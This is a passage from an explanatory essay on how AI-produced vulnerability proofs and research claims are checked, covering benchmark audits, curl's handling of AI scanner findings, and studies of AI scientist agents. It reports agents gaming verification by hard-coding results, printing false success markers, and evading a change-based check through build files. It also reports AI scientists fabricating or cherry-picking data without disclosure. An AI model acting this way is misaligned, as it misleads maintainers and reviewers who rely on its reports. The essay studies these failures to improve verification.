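| Patched counterfactual | Does the signal disappear on the repaired version? | Of 30 cases, 10 disappeared and 20 persisted |
| Strict confirmation | Does the signal match and also pass both controls? | 2 cases |

The 87 runs cover the 82 cases outside a 20-case pilot, plus five pilot cases that Chen ran again. The rows do not form a single funnel because Chen did not manage to apply every control to every signal. Four of the 20 signals that persisted on a repaired version come from the pilot and are not among the 34. Without them, 16 of 26 persisted, or 62% instead of 67%. The failure rate on the negative control is higher, at 44%, when counting only the 16 cases that produced a result, 7 of which failed.

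In Chen's case-by-case results, 14 of the 23 matching signals failed at least one control, two passed both, and seven lacked an answer on one or both. Those seven should not be counted as failures, so by this standard between two and nine of the 34 signals were soundly reproduced.

The two controls caught different errors. Two matching signals disappeared on the repaired version but still appeared with harmless input, so their tests may have been detecting a difference between versions rather than an attack. Three others disappeared with harmless input but persisted on the supposedly repaired version. A gate with only one of the controls would have accepted some of these five signals.

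One of the two confirmed cases shows what a clean result looks like. Beego, a toolkit for building web applications, had a cross-site scripting flaw. Version 2.3.5 sends an attacker's text back to the browser unchanged, so the browser can run it as code, while version 2.3.6 encodes the text so that the browser only displays it. The signal appears when the attack runs against version 2.3.5, but not with harmless input or version 2.3.6.

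### A crash that no repair could stop

The OpenSSL case, CVE-2020-1967, looked just as convincing at first. OpenSSL is a library that programs use to encrypt connections. In the real flaw, an attacker sends a malformed list of signature algorithms while opening a connection, and the program on the other end can crash when it calls an OpenSSL function to check certificates.

Instead of sending such a message, the benchmark's proof of concept calls the function directly and passes it an empty value where the connection details should be. A comment in the script describes this call as "simulate vulnerability". The program crashed, as Chen expected from the description of the flaw, so the case passed the first two steps of the ladder. Chen then ran the script on OpenSSL 1.1.1g, the official fix, and the program crashed again. Passing an empty value to this function is a misuse that can crash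 any version, so fixing the flaw makes no difference.

The crash was real, and any number of reruns on the vulnerable version would have confirmed it. But the test caused it, and a remote attacker could not, because a remote attacker chooses only what arrives over the connection, not what the program passes to its own library.

*Code-Augur* (2026) describes a bug-finding system with a rule against this mistake. The system reports only bugs it can trigger through an entry point where an attacker's data could enter the program. *Antiproof* (2026) distinguishes a proof of vulnerability, which shows in isolation that a security property fails, from a proof of exploitability, which carries out an attack on a deployed system from start to finish. A test in isolation may have privileges that no attacker would have. The OpenSSL script could crash only its own process, so it would fail a requirement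 to crash a running server from outside.

Chen found the same pattern in other cases, where scripts deliberately corrupted memory or passed invalid values and then reported the resulting crash. Some oracles counted planned behavior as an attack. In one test of the Rust programming language, the script contained a deliberate panic, Rust's term for stopping on a serious error, and the oracle reported success on both the vulnerable and the repaired version. Another script printed its success message regardless of the result.

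### What a success message is worth

Many of the benchmark's scripts output their own verdict. Chen compared these verdicts with the results of the patched counterfactual, counting a signal as genuine if it disappeared on the repaired version.

| | Signal disappeared on the repaired version | Signal persisted |
|---|---|---|
| Script announced success | 6 | 11 |
| Script did not | 4 | 9 |

The scripts announced success for 6 of the 10 genuine signals, which is a sensitivity of 60%. They stayed silent for 9 of the 20 others, which is a specificity of 45% and therefore a false positive rate of 55%. To see what an announcement is worth, take the odds that a signal is genuine before hearing the verdict and multiply them by the likelihood ratio:

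sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.60 / 0.55 ≈ 1.09

If you thought a signal had an even chance of being genuine, a script's announcement of success should raise your estimate from 50% to about 52%. In Chen's sample, where a third of the signals were genuine, it raises the figure from 33% to 35% (6 out of 17). In both cases the announcement multiplies the odds by about 1.09, compared with 1 for a coin toss and 99 for the 99% accurate medical test described earlier. The absence of an announcement is about as uninformative, since it multiplies the odds by about 0.89.

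With only 30 cases, these figures are rough. Chen's 95% confidence intervals run from 31% to 83% for sensitivity and from 26% to 66% for specificity. A success message would multiply the odds that the claim is true by about 2.4 if both values were at the top of their intervals, but by about 0.4 if both were at the bottom, in which case it would count against the claim.

The figure of 1.09 may also be too low. The comparison leaves out runs that produced no signal, and including the correct negatives among them would raise the specificity. Some of the "repaired" versions contained no repair because they relied on old Linux systems that no longer receive fixes, so a real flaw would be expected to keep producing a signal there. However, five of the ten signals counted as genuine did not match the effect in the public description, so the standard of comparison was sometimes too generous.

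The study has one author, and deciding whether a signal matches a description takes judgement. Nearly all the detailed results come from a single benchmark. Chen calls these results exploratory because the statistical tests planned in advance require cases from many papers. Chen also warns against treating the rates as estimates for the whole field.

*PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap by another method. Agents wrote proofs of concept for 20 known flaws in Java projects. To pass, a proof had to run without errors and print a success marker. In most runs, it also had to reach a suspicious place in the code that a model had selected from static analysis results. Of 338 runs, 116 passed. The researchers then traced which parts of each program had run, and only 65 of the 116 proofs had reached the code containing the flaw.

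Some of the other 51 hard-coded the expected result. Others contained the agent's own copy of the vulnerable logic and attacked that. Some printed the success marker even after their own check had failed, and others created the expected file by using the software normally.

The extra requirement seems to have helped. When agents only had to print the marker, 30 of the 52 accepted proofs missed the flaw, compared with 21 of 64 when they also had to reach the selected place. Gezgin and colleagues caution that the second group of agents also received more guidance, so the stricter check may not explain the whole difference. Even the count of 65 may be too high, because reaching a vulnerable function doesn't show that an attack on it worked. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

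### Reviewing the evidence and the code changes

One remedy is to have a separate program judge the evidence instead of relying on a success message. *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TAILOR, a group of agents that reproduces known vulnerabilities. For web applications, its verifier sorts evidence into three levels, and only evidence at the third, V3, counts as a reproduction. V1 is the raw output of the agent's tools. At V2, the verifier orders this output and links each action to what followed it. At V3, it compares the resulting chain of events with a success contract, which states the expected effect and where the verifier must be able to observe it directly.

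The verifier also looks for harmless explanations, which depend on the effect claimed.

| Claimed effect | Evidence of success | Harmless explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's code runs on the server | A unique marker appears in the output, a file or a process | The application merely repeats the marker |
| One user reads or changes another's data | The attacker obtains or alters the victim's record | The access rules allow the action anyway |
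| A script runs in a visitor's browser | The page changes, or a marker appears in a message box, the console or network traffic | The attacker's text appears in the page but does not run |
| A forged request changes protected data | The value on the server changes after the attack | The value was already different, or an authorized action changed it |

For example, in Ghost, a publishing system, anyone who knew a newsletter subscriber's identifier could unsubscribe that person without logging in. The server responds by redirecting the browser to a page that says the person has unsubscribed, but this response does not show whether anything changed. TAILOR therefore reads the subscriber's record through the administrator's interface before and after the request. The list of newsletters goes from active to empty, which is the evidence that the request worked. This comparison is a differential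 control because it depends on the difference between two observations.

In 85 cases with verdicts from both the agent and the verifier, the verifier rejected five successes the agent had claimed. He and his colleagues also replayed 51 claimed effects and reproduced 36. They added the replay because, as they acknowledge, reviewing evidence cannot rule out that an agent fabricated it. But TAILOR can accept evidence at V3 without a successful replay, so a coherent set of invented observations could still pass.

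TAILOR requires a differential control only when the success contract calls for one, which leaves a gap. In cases that involve several users, a language model writes the contract's list of controls and may leave out the one that matters. For browser scripts, TAILOR accepts a console message, among other signs, and a model exploited this kind of evidence at XBOW. The verification steps that He and colleagues describe also do not include a run on a repaired version, so an effect with the wrong cause may pass.

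An agent that can edit the software it is testing could weaken a security check and then demonstrate that the check fails. MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *MJOLNIR*, had to deal with this problem because their system, Mjolnir, looks for flaws in the low-level code that verifies a computer's other software at startup. Flaws in such code often cause no crash, and an ordinary program cannot supply the inputs that trigger them, so Mjolnir's agents write their proofs of concept as tests inside the project's own test system.

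When an agent reports that its test has verified a flaw, Mjolnir compares the agent's copy of the project with the original. It marks the proof as unverified unless the agent changed test code, changed nothing else and ran at least one test command. The check can only downgrade a claim, so it cannot turn an attempt that the agent reported as failed into a verified finding.

The check ignores whether the test passed, because a test can pass either by triggering a flaw or by confirming that the software is safe. It identifies test code mainly by words such as "test" or "mock" in a file's path, and it also treats build files as test code. An agent could therefore switch off a security check by changing a build setting. In Rust, tests can be in the same file as production code, and Mjolnir allows additions to such a file if it contains a test and the agent has deleted nothing, so an agent could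 use this rule to change the production code. The OpenSSL script would also have passed the check, since it misuses the library without altering it.

A language model then reviews the test, the agent's changes and the output, partly to catch such cases. The reviewing model is meant to reject tests that replace the code under examination with a stand-in or whose conditions hold whether or not the flaw exists. MacDonald and colleagues have not inspected every proof by hand, and they describe a verified proof as evidence for maintainers rather than proof.

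They also report a false alarm that neither step could have caught by examining the code changes. The test ran on simulated hardware, which allowed an access that the real hardware blocks. A negative control on the same simulation might well have shown no problem, because the simulation handled normal use correctly but not the attack.

### Limiting what counts as success

Many of the failures in the Java experiment were possible because the agents wrote their own tests for success. *NICE* (Nguyen, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) removes that freedom. It describes each vulnerability as a recipe, which sets up one or more virtual machines, carries out the attack and then checks the result. For the check, recipe writers choose from ten ready-made assertions, which test, for instance, whether a user has gained full control of the machine, whether a file contains a certain text, whether a program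 has crashed, or whether processor use has passed a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a fixed set makes it harder for an agent to write a test that suits the result it wants. It also helps human reviewers, who can see what the attack is claimed to have achieved without following every detail of it.

Their recipe for Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that leaked the contents of a server's memory, uses three virtual machines. A client sends a secret number to the server, and the attacker's machine then sends a malformed request and saves the response. The assertion checks whether the response contains the secret, so the secret works much like a canary.

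Other assertions are easier to satisfy. One checks only that a file exists, and the agent that writes the recipe could create that file itself because it can also run commands on the machines. A busy but harmless program can push processor use over the threshold. The fixed list therefore limits which effects count as success, but not how the agent produces them. Authors can run a recipe on a repaired version as a control, but NICE does not require it.

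In a trial on 110 known vulnerabilities, a language model ran the finished recipes and accepted 60. The researchers examined 12 of these by hand and found none wrongly accepted. This is encouraging, but even if the 12 were a random sample, the error rate could still be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence. A few tests also passed on the researchers' own machines and then failed on an automated test server.

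In *x.js*, Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026) also restrict how the agent can produce the effect. Their benchmark covers four kinds of flaw in packages for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. They divide each proof of concept into setup, attack, check and cleanup, and run the check once before the attack. If the check already succeeds, they reject the proof. This is a negative control with no attack as the harmless input, and it would catch a script that always reports success.

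The attack and the check may not use any ability that could produce the effect directly. For example, a proof that a package lets attackers run commands may not run a command itself. The researchers also trace the attacker's data through the package to confirm that it reaches the dangerous operation. These rules would have excluded most of the tricks that Gezgin and colleagues saw.

Of 1,616 vulnerabilities, 1,159 had a proof that passed all the automatic checks. Afonso and colleagues inspected a random sample of 100 of these proofs and found them all valid, which puts the likely error rate below about 3%. They also inspected ten proofs that the system had rejected for using a forbidden ability. Nine were invalid, and the tenth had called a harmless function with the same name as one that runs commands.

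The method still assumes that an attacker controls whatever a program passes to the package's public functions. A real application may never pass an outsider's data to the function in question, and a test of the package alone cannot show whether it does.

### New flaws have no repaired version

Chen's audit, the Java experiment, the trials of TAILOR and NICE, and the Node.js benchmark all used known vulnerabilities. These often have official repairs, but a repair is not always a reliable standard. Afonso and colleagues found repairs for 947 of their vulnerabilities, and 94 of these did not stop the proof of concept. Two packages were still exploitable in their latest release, although public advisories listed them as repaired. A signal that persists on a repaired version can therefore mean that the repair is bad and the claim is sound. The opposite error is also possible because, as Liu and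 colleagues note, repairs can bring unrelated changes. A proof of concept may stop working only because the new version renamed a function.

When an agent reports a new flaw, no repair exists yet, so someone has to write a trial repair before running a patched counterfactual. If the agent writes it, the agent could remove the whole feature, and the attack would then fail whether or not the claimed flaw was the cause. A trial repair is useful as a control only if it is narrow and the software still passes its normal tests.

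A negative control doesn't require a fix for the bug, so a gate can run one on almost any new finding. But it would probably have missed the mistake in the OpenSSL case. The function should work normally when given the details of a valid connection instead of an empty value, so the crash would seem to depend on the attack. Without OpenSSL 1.1.1g, the mistake would have been found only if someone had asked whether an attacker could ever supply that empty value.

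## The view that people who know the software must decide

Controls can show that a particular input causes a particular effect, but not that the effect is a security problem. Suppose a picture viewer deletes a file. If the user pressed the delete key, the viewer worked as intended. If the file disappeared because the user rotated a picture while printing it, the viewer has a bug. If it disappeared because the user opened a picture that a stranger had sent, the viewer has a vulnerability. An oracle that checks whether the file is gone returns the same result in all three cases.

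Many maintainers therefore see a gate as preparation for a decision that people who know the software must make. Those people have to work out whether the effect violates one of the software's guarantees, whether it matters to any user, and whether somebody has already reported it. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how curl's security team does this. Running the reporter's code is only one step. If the report is valid, the team works with the reporter to establish exactly what triggers the bug and what it can lead to. The team then agrees on a severity and writes a first patch, partly to check that it has understood the problem.

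### Forty-five findings with reproducers

In November 2026, the curl project had an unusually good test of how much a working proof of concept can establish. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, runs a service called OSS Scanner, which searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. A curl maintainer enrolled the project at the end of October. On 5 November, an automated email reported 45 security vulnerabilities, with 44 rated low severity and one medium in Anthropic's analysis. Each came with a written report and a proof of concept (also called a reproducer), and many included a suggested patch.

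Stenberg filed the findings as public issues over several days. Each began with the label ASSESS, and the maintainers then gave it a severity or marked it as not a vulnerability. They confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as "just bugs" and three as not even bugs. Following the remaining report would have replaced correct code in curl with an inferior version and introduced the vulnerability that the report described. Running a program can show how it behaves, but someone still has to know whether that behavior is correct.

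The 36 bugs were real enough that curl's developers started fixing them, and by 18 November only eleven of the reported problems were still open. But Stenberg calls many of them theoretical. Users report a bug when curl does something they didn't expect, whereas an AI reading the code finds problems no user has run into. Stenberg writes that if the findings stay this trivial, it would be reasonable for curl to reconsider taking part.

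### Two true positive rates for one batch

Someone who asks how accurate the scanner was can get two very different answers from the same 45 verdicts:

real defects: (5 + 36) / 45 = 91%

vulnerabilities: 5 / 45 = 11%

Both figures are valid measures of precision, but they use different meanings of "real". Nine findings in ten were worth fixing, which would please a developer who wants to clean up the code, but a security team deciding what to warn users about had to assess nine findings for every vulnerability. Anthropic (2026) uses something close to the developer's meaning on its public dashboard, where a "true positive" can be a real bug that falls outside a project's threat model. But the email to curl reported vulnerabilities, so 11% is the fairer measure of what it claimed. Stenberg's verdict fits both figures, since he found the reports to be of high quality but "way too eager" to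 call bugs vulnerabilities.

Part of the difference comes from curl, which has been raising its threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities and now rejects more issues that seem ridiculous or very unlikely. Nearly all the scanner's findings were close to this threshold, since Anthropic had rated 44 of them low. Stenberg does not say how many would have passed under the old rules. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports described ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of this batch. To match the earlier share, curl would have had to count about 17 of the 36 bugs as vulnerabilities. Stenberg describes the change as slight, so it probably explains only some of the gap.

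Anthropic had also tried to separate vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs itself. The same delivery contained 23 more findings, labeled as ordinary bugs, which the maintainers had not yet analyzed when Stenberg wrote. Even if none of these is a vulnerability, which would be the best result for the scanner, a finding picked at random from all 68 would have about a 7% chance of being one, against 11% for a finding picked from the 45 labeled as vulnerabilities. The label would have raised the odds only a little, far less than someone reading the email would expect.

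The batch fits what curl has generally seen since invented reports became rare. In the slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) describes large volumes of reports that are well-formatted and technically correct but "often wrong about security". Requiring reproduction does little to filter out a report when the crash is real but the reporter has misjudged its security impact.

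Anthropic's models have found serious flaws in other projects, such as a memory error in OpenSSL that Anthropic's dashboard lists as critical. In curl's November batch, the disagreement was over low-severity findings.

### "Confirmed" by a second reading

Six months earlier, someone had sent curl a shorter report produced by Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. The sender had access to the model and had run it on curl's roughly 178,000 lines of source code. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After a few hours of work, curl's security team had narrowed these to one, of low severity.

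"Confirmed" here meant that the model had inspected each candidate again in the source code. This is a weaker check than a rerun, but a rerun would not have helped with most of the mistakes. Three of the five findings described shortcomings already covered in curl's documentation for programmers who use the library. A proof of concept would probably have worked for these, because the library does behave as described. It would presumably also have worked for the fourth, which was an ordinary bug.

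| Report to curl | How the finder checked its claims | Claimed vulnerabilities | Real defects | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May 2026 | Second reading of the source code | 5 | 2 (40%) | 1 (20%) |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | Reproducers | 45 | 41 (91%) | 5 (11%) |

The share of real defects rose and the share of vulnerabilities stayed low, as one would expect if reproducers mainly remove claims about defects that do not exist. This comparison is weak evidence, though, because five findings are very few, and the maintainers had tightened their standards in between and fixed many of the easier bugs. The May report described about twenty other problems that it did not call vulnerabilities, and hardly any of those were false, so reading alone had worked quite well for ordinary bugs.

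### Exploits that worked only in the test setup

The same difficulty arises in web applications. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) describe how their team at Arizona State University set agents to work on about 25 of them. The agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities, each with a proof of concept that they had run against a local copy of the application. Other agents then discarded everything that a remote attacker could not control, which left about half the reports for people to check by hand. The researchers still found many false positives among these when they read the code, ran the proofs, watched what happened and, in some cases, repaired the code to see whether the attack stopped.

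Some attacks worked only in a test environment, because the agents had overlooked settings or conditions that differed from the real one. The paper's example is an automated job on GitHub that revealed the cloud account passwords of several critical applications. The agent was right that the job leaked them, but only a developer who already had access to the organisation's GitHub credentials could start it, so an outsider would have to break in first. This example seems to be as much about whom the organisation trusts as about test settings.

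The agent misunderstood the access rules in other reports. In one case, two users had connected their accounts to the same outside application. The agent correctly concluded that user A could reach user B's data through it, but the business's rules already gave both users access to the same data. A would have retrieved a canary planted in B's records on every run. To expose the mistake, the validator would need a third user, C, whose data A is not supposed to see. If A can't reach C's records, the application is enforcing its rules. But someone has to know the rules to choose C.

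Bajaj and colleagues do not say how many of the roughly 100 remaining reports were false, so their experience gives no false positive rate. They still say that running the proofs filtered out false positives effectively in their work as a whole, which also covered operating systems and device firmware. For web applications, they recommend telling agents more precisely which vulnerabilities count and testing in environments that mirror the real ones.

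One of their firmware cases supports that advice. An agent found blank encryption keys in a device's Bluetooth code and reported a vulnerability. When the researchers pressed it to validate the claim, it captured the device's Bluetooth traffic and found no encryption at all. The device's configuration never activated the code with the blank keys, so the agent withdrew its finding. The agent could learn this from the real device's behavior without a maintainer's explanation, but a system's behavior usually doesn't show who is entitled to see a customer's records.

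### How serious is it?

People who agree that a finding is a vulnerability may still disagree about how severe it is. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws that its models have found in open-source software, with severity ratings from up to three sources: Claude, an outside security firm and the project's maintainers. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities.

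The dashboard of 2 November has no data that would confirm or contradict these figures, because its table compares Claude only with the outside firms, a comparison that looks quite different.

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

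Claude and the firms gave the same rating to 88% of the 1,868 findings. Claude rated 1,430 (77%) as high or critical, and the firms rated 1,411 (76%) that way. When they disagreed, the firm's rating was lower three times out of four, but mostly just "high" instead of "critical". If the firms saw Claude's ratings before settling on their own, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

So Claude's severity ratings differ widely from the maintainers' but hardly at all from those of other outsiders. We would expect this if severity depends on knowledge that mostly the maintainers have. However, the two comparisons cover different findings. Claude rated 91.5% of Garrity's sample high or critical, against 77% of the findings in the dashboard's table. Anthropic says it gives priority to critical and high-severity findings when it reports flaws. Selecting findings for their high ratings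 favors overestimates, so a second assessor will tend to rate them lower even if neither assessor is biased.

The data also leaves out some disagreement, because a maintainer's severity rating appears in the ledger only if the maintainer has provided one, typically in a published security advisory. Maintainers who decide that a finding is an ordinary bug have no reason to publish an advisory. In a batch like curl's in November, the comparison would probably omit 40 of the 45 findings, the ones on which the finder and the maintainers disagreed most. Garrity's figures may therefore exaggerate the disagreement about confirmed vulnerabilities and miss the larger disagreement about what counts as a vulnerability.

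Nobody can tell from the ledger why Claude's severity ratings differ from the maintainers'. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, points out that it omits the inputs to CVSS, the standard formula for scoring severity. These would show whether Claude had misjudged the damage a flaw could do or how easily an attacker could reach it. Anthropic says the ratings differ because projects often have their own severity rules, which Claude does not have when it assesses a flaw, so one maintainer may rate as low what another rates as critical. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree about severity, with exceptions such as credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw.

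### Has someone already found it?

A working proof of concept doesn't show that a flaw is new. Several people now run similar tools on the same code, and Stenberg's October slides list duplicates among the problems this causes. In the September ledger, Garrity counted 18 findings that the maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. A gate could catch many such cases by running the proof again on the project's newest code just before sending the report. But only the people who receive the reports know whether somebody else has already reported the flaw privately and is waiting for a fix.

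Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that proved to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. If others already knew of a flaw, Anthropic withdraws the entry or marks it differently. The rise in duplicates from 2 in September to 1,670 in November therefore shows how often Anthropic recorded one bug more than once, not that other researchers are finding the bugs first, as VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) suggests. Recognising duplicates also takes judgement, since two proofs may crash a program in different places because of a single bug, and seeing that one repair will stop both requires some understanding of the code.

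### Could an agent learn the rules?

One reply is that maintainers could write down their threat model and give it to the agent. Much of the information the agents in these cases lacked would fit in a sentence or two.

| Mistaken finding | What the agent needed to know | Would a written rule have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| A job on GitHub reveals cloud passwords | Only trusted developers can start the job | Yes |
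| User A can reach user B's data | Both users are entitled to the data | Yes, if someone had recorded who may see what |
| The curl library has certain shortcomings | The documentation already warns about them | The text existed, but the agent would have had to apply it |
| curl misbehaves in very unlikely circumstances | How unlikely is too unlikely to count | Only in part |

curl already publishes a good deal of this. The website's security pages, such as curl's *CVEs*, link to a disclosure policy and a list of known risks. The 2026 reports are still a poor test of the reply, because it is unclear how much of this material the models had. The Mythos scan covered the directories with curl's source code, so the model may never have opened the documentation that would have ruled out three of its findings. And Claude's severity ratings, by Anthropic's account, do not take projects' own rules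 into consideration.

The outside firms' ratings hint at what more context would do. Anthropic says the firms take a project's context into account and tend to give lower ratings as a result. Yet they rated only about one percentage point fewer findings high or critical than Claude did. Either the projects' rules rarely affect whether a flaw is rated high, or professional outsiders who know about the rules still don't apply them as maintainers would. The second possibility would weaken the case for giving an agent a document of those rules, but the figures don't show which is true.

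The last row of the table is a problem for any written rule. When curl's maintainers raised the threshold for low severity, neither the code nor the bugs had changed. The maintainers had decided that certain unlikely problems no longer deserved a public warning. An agent could apply that decision once somebody had written it down, but it would need new instructions the next time the maintainers changed their minds. It could not have made the decision for them, because the decision concerns how many warnings users should have to read and how a small team should spend its time.

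Researchers could measure how well agents apply such rules. Because curl now assesses minor findings in public, they could give an agent the project's policy and past verdicts, then ask it to classify new findings before the maintainers do. Overall accuracy would be a misleading score, because a program that called every finding in the November batch "not a vulnerability" would be right 89% of the time but miss all five vulnerabilities. A fair test would report how many vulnerabilities the agent recognised and how many other bugs it wrongly classified as vulnerabilities, and it would need far more than five confirmed vulnerabilities.

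### Do outside reports still save work?

Maintainers may have to make the final decision anyway, and *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) argues that a stranger's report no longer helps them much. Valsorda used to lead the Go programming language's security team, and taught new members that they owed vulnerability reports a prompt and careful response, unlike ordinary bug reports. Researchers who sent those reports were offering rare insight, and by keeping the flaw private they gave the project time to ship a fix before attackers could use it.

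According to Valsorda, language models have undermined both halves of this bargain. Maintainers can run a model on their own code and get much the same findings. Attackers can do the same, so a researcher's silence protects users less than it did. The ability to tell which potential issues are real is now scarce, and a reporter whom the maintainers have no reason to trust can't supply it. Searching through an inbox of reports gives "approximately the same signal-to-noise ratio" as searching through a model's output.

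curl's experience both supports and undermines this argument. Stenberg thinks that if curl had not asked Anthropic for the November findings, someone else would probably have found and reported them. But the claim that everyone gets the same results looks too strong. On 24 August 2026 Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's security tool showed an empty list. A day later, Stenberg credited the security company AISLE with 29 findings. According to Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, these led to six CVEs. Fort is writing on AISLE's own website, but the empty lists and the 29 findings come from Stenberg's public posts. Here an outsider found vulnerabilities that the maintainers' own tools had missed.

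The 29 reports led to six CVEs, about one for every five reports, so the maintainers still had to sort the results. Valsorda's argument is stronger on this point, although it leaves out what an evidence package can do. Maintainers can run a stranger's proof of concept in their own environment, with their own controls, without having to trust the stranger. If it fails, they can often set the report aside without studying its reasoning. They have no comparable way to check a stranger's opinion that a bug is serious, and almost all the disagreement in the November batch was about such opinions.

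## The view that research claims need a checked record, not just a rerun

Maintainers can run a proof of concept for a bug and see whether the program crashes, but research claims can seldom be checked by triggering a single event. "The new training schedule raises accuracy by two points" summarizes a comparison that depends on the data, baselines and settings the researcher chose, and on the results they left out. A rerun repeats only the choices that remain in the final code. It will return the same two points even if the researcher tried twenty schedules and reported the one that scored best by chance, if the number labeled "accuracy" measures something else, or if the experiment was too small to test the idea.

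Selective reporting is easy to put into numbers. Suppose twenty schedules are equally good, and each produces a classifier that is right 80% of the time. On a test set of 1,000 images, chance typically moves each score up or down by about 1.3 percentage points:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013

If the scores vary independently, the highest of the twenty will be about 82.4% on average. A paper that mentions only the schedule with that score can claim a gain of more than two points. Listing the other nineteen runs would show that luck could explain the gain.

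People who want a checked record want that list and, more generally, a link from each claim to the run, file or publication behind it, so that someone other than the author can follow it.

### Invented data and selected results

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source AI scientists for this kind of problem. Agent Laboratory carries out a person's research idea, and The AI Scientist v2 is a version of The AI Scientist that needs no code templates. The researchers invented a task so that the underlying language models could not have seen it in training. Each example is a row of colored shapes. A classifier should accept the row only if it follows a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red".

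They then secretly flipped the labels of 20% or 30% of the test examples. A classifier that had learned the rule perfectly would match only 80% or 70% of the test labels. With 10,000 test examples, chance would rarely add a full percentage point, so a score well above that level meant that the system had either seen the test labels or not used the test set it was given.

Neither system trained on the test labels, but The AI Scientist v2 scored above the ceiling in five of its 20 runs, including three scores of 100%. In those five runs it had used only part of the data or generated its own dataset, and it did not always disclose this in its papers. Agent Laboratory also used partial or generated data in two of 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper. In one of those runs, it scored 66% on made-up data. The ceiling was 70%, so the score alone did not reveal this. The log showed that it had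 made up the dataset to speed up training or prototyping. Rerunning the code would probably have confirmed all seven scores, because the code would have generated or selected the same kind of data again.

Luo and colleagues tested for selective reporting by examining how the systems choose between their own experiments. Each system runs several experiments and uses a scoring function to decide which one to develop or report. Good practice is to choose by performance on validation data, set aside for this purpose, and to use the test data only once, at the end. The researchers collected 20 projects with five candidate experiments each, whose training, validation and test scores all gave the same ranking. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A function that ignored test scores would have kept choosing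 the same candidates.

| | Chose the best candidate: original scores | Chose the best candidate: reversed test scores | Chose the worst candidate: original scores | Chose the worst candidate: reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82% | 31.5% | 0% | 49% |

"Best" and "worst" here refer to training and validation scores. Test scores clearly influenced both systems, but the experiment does not measure how much this inflates the results in a typical paper, since ordinary projects rarely have such a sharp conflict between these scores and the test scores. A human researcher might also distrust a model that did well in training and badly on the test. It is safer to hide the test scores until the choice is final.

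The AI Scientist v2 also favored easy benchmarks. When the researchers offered it 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty, along with the best previous score on each, 47% of its choices came from the easiest level, compared with 18% when they left out the scores. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were.

Luo and colleagues tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect four faults in research projects: poor choice of benchmarks, leaked test data, misuse of metrics and selective reporting. For each fault, they prepared 200 projects, half of which had it.

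| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51% | 74% |
| Faulty projects flagged | 47% | 78% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44% | 30% |
| Selectively reported projects flagged | 32% | 67% |

From the paper alone, the model did about as well as a coin toss. The logs and code helped a great deal, but a false positive rate of 30% is still high. If one project in ten had a given fault, only about 22% of the model's warnings would be right:

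(0.1 × 0.78) / (0.1 × 0.78 + 0.9 × 0.30) ≈ 0.22

An audit of this quality can suggest which papers deserve a closer look, but it would be a poor reason to reject one. The audit used a 2025 model, and a stronger one would probably do better.

The Chinese magazine 科技导报 reports in *AI科研智能体违反科研诚信准则* (2026) that Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, said the findings deserve serious attention and that such tools now carry many disclaimers. The disclaimers have not solved the problem. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) describes a newer study of 135 AI-generated papers. The study found integrity defects in 114 of them, and only three of the nine agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review.

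### Tying each claim to its evidence

A system can record the evidence for each claim as it writes, instead of looking for faults afterwards. Google built one that does this. It is called ScientistOne in the research paper (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026, *ScientistOne*) and the Science One Framework in the company's July announcement (Meng and Pfister, 2026, *Science One Framework*). It follows a standard called Chain-of-Evidence, which requires every claim to have a recorded link to a source that supports it.

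The system begins with two to four papers on the topic, follows their citations through a scholarly database and reads up to 100 papers in full. It then develops several solutions in parallel, and a separate program scores each one. Before writing finished text, it drafts an outline that tags every factual claim with a pointer to its evidence, such as a line in the experimental log, an entry in a score file or a publication.

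Ordinary code checks that the tagged files exist and that the headline score is the one the best solution achieved. A language model looks for contradictions and exaggeration, and the system rewrites the outline, for up to two rounds. Turning the outline into prose can reintroduce errors, so a component called the Claim Verifier then checks the draft paper.

| Type of claim | Where the link must lead | How the Claim Verifier checks it |
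|---|---|---|
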